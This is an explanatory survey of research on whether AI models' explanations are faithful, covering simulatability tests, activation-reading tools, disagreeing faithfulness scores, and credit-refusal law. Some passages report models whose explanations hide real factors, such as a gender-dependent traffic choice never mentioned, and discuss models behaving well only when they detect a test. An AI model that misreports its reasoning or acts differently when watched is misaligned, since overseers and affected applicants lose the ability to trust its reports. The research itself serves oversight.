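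Artificial edits can also produce cases that don't occur. When Mayne and colleagues applied the concept-editing method of Matton and colleagues to cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it answers about real ones.

Mayne and colleagues avoid this by taking related inputs from existing datasets. Six of their seven datasets contain records on topics such as heart disease, income and employee turnover. They sorted numbers such as age into ranges and paired records that differed in at most two features. They included a mix of correct labels so that the answer would vary. The seventh dataset contains traffic dilemmas generated by a program. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

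### Results for 18 models

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models tested. The improvement, averaged over five reader models, ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11% to 37%. These are the results for five of the models, all since superseded:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
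| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Results varied more between datasets than between most models. The average normalised gain was 42.8% on diabetes records but 6.0% on traffic dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so readers would have predicted the model better without its explanations.

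The gain also depends on the reader. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a reader from 65.0% to 76.9%, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Part of the gain came from correcting the readers' bias toward predicting that the model would change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. An explanation might not need to be very accurate to correct this bias.

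### Explanations that mislead every reader

The last column of the table shows how often all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. Across the models Mayne and colleagues list, the rate ranged from about 6% to 15%. They call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little overstated because the count includes cases where the readers would have been wrong without the explanation.

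Models also give different answers when asked the same question again, and a reader can't predict this variation from an explanation of a single answer. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal reader who always knows the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this reader would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, while the actual gain was 35.6%. Randomness therefore explains some of the failures, but not most.

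In one traffic dilemma, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the four men. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

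In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. This doesn't fit the idea, which the previous example might suggest, that models mostly mislead readers about sensitive attributes. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

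### Sentences, single words and chains of thought

The same procedure can compare different kinds of explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small open-weight models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The reader, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, across 1,204 question pairs.

Some explanations came from an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures how the output changes. A template then presented the result as text, with a phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" before the highest-ranked sentence. Others came from the models themselves. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the share of answers the reader predicted exactly.

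| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

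Single words didn't help, probably because the reader couldn't tell how the model had used them. Rewriting the template as fluent text added little, although the result was presumably much nicer to read. Listing three sentences from the passage in the template instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

Chains of thought helped most, but in one example the reader may have learned more about the passage than about the model. The reader had to predict how a model would answer a new question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the reader predicted a date. The chain of thought said that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, which nearly answers the new question by itself, and the reader then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

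Chains of thought don't always have this advantage. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user were more useful for prediction than their reasoning text, which was over five times as long. Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought and explanations written after the answer had similar precision.

### How much of the gain is about this model in particular

An explanation could also help a reader by describing a sensible approach that most models would take to this kind of question. To test this, Hong and Roth used one model's chains of thought to predict the other models' answers. Llama's chains of thought added 24.0 points when the reader was predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models, so about three-quarters of the gain carried over.

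In the test described earlier, Mayne and colleagues swapped a model's explanations for those of models from other families. The outside explanations produced normalised gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own, so roughly nine-tenths of the gain didn't require an explanation from the model itself.

### Readers that solve the task themselves

A reader model can also do well by ignoring the explanation and working out the answer itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had reader models predict how a classifier would label texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The classifier mislabeled half the test texts, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

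Readers that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Texts that the classifier labelled correctly can contribute at most 0.5 to that score, so the readers must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They had seen no examples of its behaviour, so they apparently made many of the same mistakes independently.

Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly, and their quality seemed to make little difference. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with terms like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave academic terms like "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that label. Both methods got an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most clearly on the harder task of telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

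Hiding the class names behind labels like "Class_1" can stop readers from solving the task themselves, but Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations for revealing the names. A dummy explanation that only revealed the names beat every real method they compared it with. They recommend testing on many inputs that the classifier gets wrong, comparing explanation methods with such a dummy, and using several readers.

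### Do tools that read activations help?

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. If a tool can describe them in words, its output might help a reader predict what the model will do. To test this on behaviour that nobody had planted, Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE, which produced the earlier example of the function with misleading parameter names. It works in four steps:

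1. The model under study gives 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, gets new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge model checks how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

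A complete investigation costs one or two dollars. Each experiment then yields a claim for a reader to assess, that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims aren't obviously false, because the investigator thought they were worth testing.

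The reader sees the conversation and the claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also consult one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few features, each with a short label.

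The table gives AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUROC measures how often the reader gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the reader has | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
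| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved prediction for any reader, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More tool calls didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better prompts and settings.

The tools' output included many relevant concepts but hardly ever explained how they were connected. Karvonen and colleagues took 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour and searched the natural-language autoencoder's output for a statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. They found such a statement for only 3 claims. Weaker hints were common, but the reader could mostly get the same information from the conversation.

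Some of the tool's output misled the reader. When a user asked what goals streamers set, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. Before using the tool, the reader had leaned towards the right answer, that changing this default would change which channel Gemma looked up. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the reader decided that the change would make no difference.

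Similar tools have helped researchers find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such behaviours often show up as a concept that the prompt doesn't explain. In CHIVE's cases, however, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and the reader needs to know whether it mattered.

The test let readers inspect activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well an ideal reader could do under this rule. In practice, anyone who can query the model could try the edit, so the result matters more as a warning about questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested.

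Self-explanations did no better in this setting. Ordinary explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B gave no improvement to any of five readers. This conflicts with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, but their models were making yes-or-no decisions about short records, while CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. A loan application is much more like the records. (A later section covers training models on CHIVE's experiments and on how well readers predict them.)

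### Human readers

Explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. They told them to predict what the "robot" would say rather than what was true. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

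The volunteers made 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, so the difference in accuracy is about 14 predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The change also varied by kind of question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up included an extra relevant fact and fell by 2 when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up.

The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. They tended to do well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition the explanation didn't discuss, they often had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

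Reader models improved far more in the same study, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. They were allowed to decline to predict, so some of the improvement may come from attempting more questions once they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 can stand in for human readers, but this result suggests checking that for each new task. (How explanations affect people's own decisions is the subject of a later section.)

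### Predicting a decision without describing how the model made it

The main objection to these tests is that an explanation, like an extracted rule, can predict a model's behaviour without describing its computation. Hong and Roth accept this and say that an explanation can improve prediction even if it is a post-hoc rationalisation.

The swapped explanations strengthen the objection. A model from another company has no access to what happened inside the model that made the decision, but its explanations were about nine-tenths as useful for prediction as that model's own. A high simulatability gain is therefore not enough to establish faithfulness.

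Defenders of the tests reply that people usually want explanations so they can predict what a model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb", and whose explanation accurately states this rule. The policy would be poor, but an auditor who knew it could work out which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would answer, without knowing how the network detects the word.

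Mayne and colleagues add that as models improve, they will be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Their explanations will then affect their answers less often, so a useful test can't depend on the explanation having caused the answer.

This reply works well for applicant 100, who wants to know what would get her the loan. It works less well for someone worried about untested situations, because two computations can give the same output on every tested input and different outputs on the next one. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could get an excellent score for explanations that never mention the test. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average and gives no guarantee about the worst case. They also leave open whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to mislead.

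A wrong prediction is easier to interpret. Suppose the bank's language model gives debt as its only reason for refusing applicant 100, but then consistently refuses 110 as well. The bank can tell that the explanation is wrong without looking inside the model.

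## Choosing a faithfulness score when scores disagree

The bank now has many ways to score an explanation, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This happens even with the loan formula, where we know exactly how the model works.

Applicant 111 has a high income, low debt and a stable job, and the model approves her with a score of 0.9. Suppose one explanation names her income as the reason and another names her job. We compare them by removing features, which means setting them to 0. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when we remove the named feature, and sufficiency is how far it falls when we keep only that feature.

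| Reason given | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Job | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Comprehensiveness ranks income above the job, and sufficiency does the reverse. Both calculations are right, but they disagree because income interacts with debt, so it matters a lot on the full application and not at all by itself. If both explanations also name debt, both rankings reverse. Comprehensiveness then ranks debt and job above debt and income (0.7 against 0.5), while sufficiency ranks debt and income above debt and job (0.2 against 0.3, where lower is better).

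Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a four-feature model and three sets of attributions for one of its outputs. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different set first. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so unusual model behavior doesn't explain the disagreement.

Scores for written explanations disagree too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared one score that averages three checks with another that uses a single check. The two scores gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. The cutoff matters because the first score labelled only the top quarter as faithful. If the second labelled half of the explanations as faithful, two unrelated scores would also disagree half the time.

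Dhaini and colleagues then used the scores to pick worked examples for prompts. On school maths problems, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 6 percentage points lower with examples picked by the first score than with random examples, and 41 points lower with examples picked by the second.

### Testing a score on explanations with a known answer

We can choose between scores by testing them on explanations whose faithfulness we already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing the information stored in a model. They edit one version to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

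The bank could do the same with two versions of its language model, one that refuses every applicant with high debt and one that refuses every applicant without a stable job. Both refuse applicant 100, but "debt too high" is a faithful explanation for only the first.

A score's causal diagnosticity is how often it gets such pairs right:

diagnosticity = pairs where the faithful explanation scores strictly higher / all pairs

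Zaman and Srivastava tested seven scores on four tasks: fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several facts. They used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which gives eight results per score. Four of the scores measure whether altering a chain of thought changes the answer.

| Score | What it looks for | Lowest to highest diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | Explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0 in all eight |
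| Simulatability | Explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.01–0.08 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Answer and explanation depend on the same parts of the input | 0.35–0.90 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | Same | 0.32–0.94 |
| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 0.29–0.75 |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 0.27–0.82 |
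| Adding mistakes | Putting an error in the reasoning changes the answer | 0.41–0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning leaves the answer alone | 0.51–0.61 |

Guessing would give 0.5, and no score reliably beat that on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest. All eight of its results were above 0.5, but only five were significantly so. No score was significantly better than chance on the questions that need several facts, but that task had only 200 examples, so even 0.56 could be luck.

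The zeros at the top of the table make the first two scores look worse than they are, because the formula counts a tie as a miss. Both scores are binary, so each explanation either passes or fails, and the two explanations often get the same mark. A score that always tied would get 0, although it is no worse than a coin flip.

This also affects the comparison between binary and continuous scores. Zaman and Srivastava scored the four chain-of-thought tests on Qwen both by whether the answer changed and by how much its probability changed. The continuous scores had higher diagnosticity in all 16 comparisons, averaging 0.55 against 0.08 for the binary scores. Much of that difference must come from breaking ties. Continuous scores are still preferable because they can separate explanations that binary scores can't, but 0.55 is only slightly better than guessing.

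### What the synthetic explanations leave out

For the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava wrote synthetic explanations that state the edited fact directly, so every pair contrasts one clear reason with another. Real explanations are vaguer, and they often fail by leaving something out, like the ones in an earlier section that never mentioned gender. A score could do well on the synthetic pairs and still miss such omissions.

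Diagnosticity was generally lower when Qwen wrote its own explanations. Across the different scores, these results correlated strongly with those from synthetic explanations (0.90 to 0.99). Zaman and Srivastava take this as support for using synthetic explanations, which take fewer resources to produce, but I would expect a high correlation anyway when some values are near 0 and the rest are near 0.5. On the analogy and counting tasks, Qwen's explanations often didn't mention the edited fact.

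The model edits can also fail. To check them, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation in each pair, as they expected. On the analogies, it did so less than half the time. CC-SHAP's best result, 0.94, comes from that task, so it isn't strong evidence for CC-SHAP.

Faithfulness scores can also be checked against expert labels. Shen and colleagues compared eleven automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning with labels from two experts. A language model that judged the whole chain of thought did best in most cases, with F1 scores from 64.6 to 79.2 on text from two small open models and from 41.6 to 71.2 on text from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, both this model and the experts had only the text, so they may agree partly because they respond to the same suspicious wording. Detectors that alter the reasoning did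 best where each step depends on the last, as in mathematics.

### The choices inside a score

Shanklin and colleagues ask an earlier question: which score is measuring the right thing? They write each score in the form

faithfulness = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which comparisons ω to make between the original input and changed ones, ℓ says what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and A combines the results. They rewrite eight existing scores this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. These are four of them:

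| Score | Comparison | Counts in its favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | Score falls | One comparison only |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | Score stays high | One comparison only |
| Infidelity | Change the input at random | Attributions predict the size of the change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | Larger attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |

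They argue that an explanation such as "income" could mean either that the approval depended on income or that income was enough to support it. For applicant 111, income scores better than the job on the first claim and worse on the second. Someone has to decide which claim the explanation should make, and justify that choice by how people will use the explanation, because asking which score measures faithfulness correctly won't resolve the disagreement.

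I find this convincing for the loan example, but the framework only covers scores computed by changing the input to a fixed model and reading its output. Anyone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal steps disagrees about the concept of faithfulness itself, which Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge would be a deeper dispute. They also leave open whether some choices, such as what to replace removed features with, are part of the claim or just part of the measurement. Tests like causal diagnosticity are still necessary, because a score can be designed for the right question and still measure the answer badly.

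### What the law requires after a credit refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses an applicant to give the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

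In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued circulars applying this duty to complex algorithms, but withdrew them in 2025. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the law and the official interpretation remain in effect, and a 2026 change to Regulation B left the duty to notify in place.

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22, which have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that produced the assessment told her little except that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

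An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to give the woman it had scored the formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU's ruling, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, requires the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the firm does not have to hand over the algorithm. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand and challenge the decision.

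Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. It lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The National Law Review reports that credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses.

The start date of this right is less clear. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. Since the right covers only high-risk systems, though,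 2 December 2027 is the safer date to rely on for credit.

These duties call for different scores. An American notice lists the factors in a decision but not how much each one counted, so a score that checks the size of each attribution tests more than the notice contains. An applicant in the EU must be able to challenge the decision, and the single word "debt" probably doesn't give her enough information to do that.

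### Testing a bank's method for choosing reasons

Researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed a method for writing these notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of the method's design choices.

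One is the reference applicant. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, so they argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The method allows that, but the bank's example uses a much stronger applicant, one at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

More than one approved applicant can count as "close to the threshold", and the choice between them can change the reasons given. In the loan model, the approved applicant with the lowest score is 011. Compared with 011, applicant 100 loses 0.35 for debt and 0.2 for her job, so a two-reason notice names both. The approved applicant who differs from 100 in the fewest features is 110. Compared with 110, the whole gap of 0.5 comes from debt, so the job isn't a reason.

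The regulation's example doesn't settle this either. It compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, which works for a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. But the loan model's 0.3IL term depends on both income and debt.

The other choice is how to treat such interactions. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high use of available credit. Together these raise the log-odds of default (a scale on which separate effects add up) by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, the notice would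 give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the same weakness as occlusion, because when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, it misses both. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule. In their example, the bank could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, which the official interpretation permits.

The loan model has a similar problem. For applicant 000 and reference 111, the shares are 0.35 for debt, 0.2 for the job and 0.15 for income, so a two-reason notice names debt and job. Fixing those two would raise her score to 0.6, but fixing debt and income would raise it to 0.7.

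### Do larger models explain themselves more faithfully?

Researchers have reached conflicting answers to this question, partly because they scored different things.

| Study | What counted as success | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | Explanation mentions the inserted words that mattered | Up |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's own edit reverses its answer | Up |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explanation helps a reader predict other answers | Up for Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, none for proprietary models |
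| Parcalabescu and Frank | Answer and explanation depend on the same inputs | Mixed |
| Matton and colleagues | Explanation cites the concepts that had an effect | Down |

More capable models do better on some of these tasks. For example, a model that has to reverse its own answer by editing a film review must write a convincing review of the opposite kind, and larger models do this better. Kalyvas and colleagues found that each doubling in size roughly doubled the odds of success. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a model that succeeds half the time would rise to 67% after one doubling, then 80%, then 89%. The trend is therefore much harder to see among models that already do well.

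The studies also cover different ranges of models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly and that increasing size stops helping once models are modestly capable. The proprietary models they tested were all fairly strong, and the researchers found little benefit from letting models reason for longer. Matton and colleagues' downward trend comes from three models. The makers don't publish the models' sizes, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so I would give the trend little weight.

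Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer unfaithful chains of thought than two small open models, but 15% to 25% of the stronger models' chains were still unfaithful. The detector results above suggest that these unfaithful chains are harder to spot. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better explanations. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 88.6% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 75.3%, but Qwen had slightly more unfaithful chains (26% against 22%).

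The scores may not work equally well at every model size, either. When Zaman and Srivastava tested four of them on Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion weights, diagnosticity rose with size on some tasks and fell on others. The evidence supports expecting better explanations from a medium-sized model than from a tiny one in the same family, but not trusting the largest model's explanations because of its size.

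### A procedure for choosing and reporting a score

1. Turn the explanation into a claim that the model's outputs could contradict. For a refusal notice, the bank might choose "if the named factors had matched the reference applicant's, you would have got the loan".
2. Choose comparisons that test this claim. Record the reference applicant and which features change together, and check that the changed inputs describe people who could exist.
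3. Decide what counts as success and how to combine the results. An applicant cares whether the decision changes, while a developer looking for a bug may care about small changes in the score. An average can hide the people who got a misleading notice, so count them separately.
4. Try the score on cases with known answers, including explanations chosen at random. Give half a point for a tie.
5. Settle all of this before scoring the bank's own explanations. Otherwise the bank can pick whichever score makes them look best.
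6. Report the choices and the reasons for them, the result for random explanations, and a second score that tests a different claim.

Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between scores as measurement uncertainty. That makes sense when the scores are meant to test the same claim. If they test different claims, averaging them would hide a real difference, so the bank should report both.

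Here is such a report for the five applicants the loan model rejects, using the Wells Fargo method with reference 111. The second score is the number of notices that list more than the applicant needs to change.

| Notice | Fixing everything named gets the loan | Names more than necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One shortfall chosen at random | 3 of 5 on average | 0 of 5 |
| Largest share only | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
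| Up to two largest shares | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The one-reason notice fails applicant 000, who needs two changes. The two-reason notice works for everyone, but it names applicant 100's job unnecessarily.

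## Finding and filtering contradictory explanations

Most scores judge one explanation at a time, but applicant 100 can ask the bank more than once why it refused her. If one reply tells her that a stable job would have been enough and the next tells her that it wouldn't, she knows one of them is wrong without knowing anything about the model. Five kinds of agreement can fail in this way:

| What should agree | A failure with the loan model |
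|---|---|
| Explanation and answer | "Her high income makes up for the debt, so she qualifies. Decision: refuse." |
| Explanations of one input, requested in two wordings | "A stable job would have been enough" and "A stable job would not have been enough" |
| Explanations of related inputs | For 011, "low income doesn't matter once debt is low", but for 010, "refused because of low income" |
| Explanations in different forms | The attributions rank debt first, but the written reason names only the job |
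| Stated claim and behaviour | "I approve everyone with a stable job", but the model refuses 101 |

### Differences that are not contradictions

Two different explanations of a decision can both be true. Applicant 010 has low debt but neither a high income nor a stable job, and scores 0.4. Applicant 111 has all three and scores 0.9. Income accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 gap and the job for 0.2, so "your income was the main problem" is correct. "A stable job would have got you the loan" is also correct, because the model approves 011, the same applicant with a stable job. A filter that treated every difference between explanations as a contradiction would discard one of these correct explanations.

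Two explanations contradict each other only if they imply opposite outcomes for the same applicant and the same change. The bank should therefore first rewrite each explanation as a claim about what a specific change would do, such as "if only the job changed, the model would approve". Some explanations, such as "employment was a concern", are too vague to rewrite this way. They contradict almost nothing, so a model can look consistent just because its explanations are vague.

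Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model can give different explanations for the same input, and that removing a comma can change its prediction. It makes sense to repeat the same question several times before blaming a difference on the wording.

### Asking again and comparing the replies

The simplest check is to reword the question, ask it in a fresh context and compare the replies. Comparing them by text similarity doesn't work well, because a single "not" can reverse an explanation without changing the rest of the text. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning in 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same item under two conditions. The reasoning behind opposite answers had a similarity score of 0.78, almost as high as the 0.82 for reasoning behind matching answers. Texts about unrelated items scored 0.14.

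An inference model, which decides whether one text implies or contradicts another (the task in e-SNLI), judges such pairs better. The same check can test whether an explanation supports its answer. *SMARTER* (2025) used GPT-4o mini this way on explanations of toxicity labels and found that over 96% supported their labels. This check is easy to pass, because an explanation can argue for the right label and still give the wrong reason.

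*TrAC* (2026) prompts the model for the answer again, using only its finished reasoning. In one illustration, the reasoning ends with "x − 2 = 8" and the model returns 8. When "The final answer is" follows the reasoning, the model continues with 10. This mismatch reveals the error.

Attributions need a different comparison, because what matters is mostly their order. Kendall's tau compares two rankings:

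τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If one reply ranks debt, job, income and another ranks job, debt, income, two of the three pairs are in the same order and τ is 1/3. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* on models that had to decide whether two records, such as product listings, described the same thing. They asked for explanations with a plain prompt, with worked examples and with step-by-step reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, τ across prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6.

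Agreement between different forms was also poor. The models scored whole fields, such as a product's name, and separately scored the words in them. The two rankings often had a correlation near zero. To compare attributions with counterfactuals, Teofili and colleagues calculated

agreement = attributions of the features the counterfactual changes / all attributions

Applicant 100's attributions are 0.5 for debt and 0.2 for the job, so advice to lower the debt scores 0.71 and advice to find a job scores 0.29. A low score is only a reason to look closer, since the correct job advice for applicant 010 scores just 0.4. At the level of single words, agreement was weak for all three models.

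### Working out what an explanation implies

The explanation "Refused for lack of a stable job" implies that the model would approve the same applicant if they had a stable job. Running the model on input 101, which describes that applicant with a stable job, tests this. For free-text explanations, someone has to write the follow-up question and work out which answer would be consistent with the explanation.

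*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) automates this step. The program breaks the question and the explanation into short statements, links those that share a term, and turns them into yes-or-no questions with expected answers. In the best version, 45% of attempts produced a question that at least two of three annotators gave full marks, 25% produced a flawed question, and 30% produced nothing usable. More than a third of the questions it would ask were therefore flawed, and a wrong expected answer can make a consistent model look inconsistent. The test covered only 20 explanations from one old model, and it measured the quality of the questions but not how many contradictions they found.

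### Searching for inputs that provoke a contradiction

Waiting for contradictions to turn up is slow. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, searched for them in a model trained on e-SNLI's sentence pairs. The search kept the first sentence and varied the second:

1. Train a second network to work backwards, from the first sentence and an explanation to a second sentence that would fit them.
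2. Take one of the model's explanations and write statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by swapping templates, for instance from "one cannot X and Y simultaneously" to "X implies Y".
3. Give each contradictory statement to the backwards network, which proposes a new second sentence.
4. Run the original model on the new pair and check whether its explanation is one of the contradictory statements.

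For a picture caption about a man snowboarding, the model explained one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". Starting from 9,824 test cases, the search found 540 distinct contradictory pairs. In a sample of 100, 82% used realistic sentences, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5 per 100 test cases. The search counted only exact matches with its list, so it missed contradictions that were worded differently. An earlier check of examples by hand had found no contradictions.

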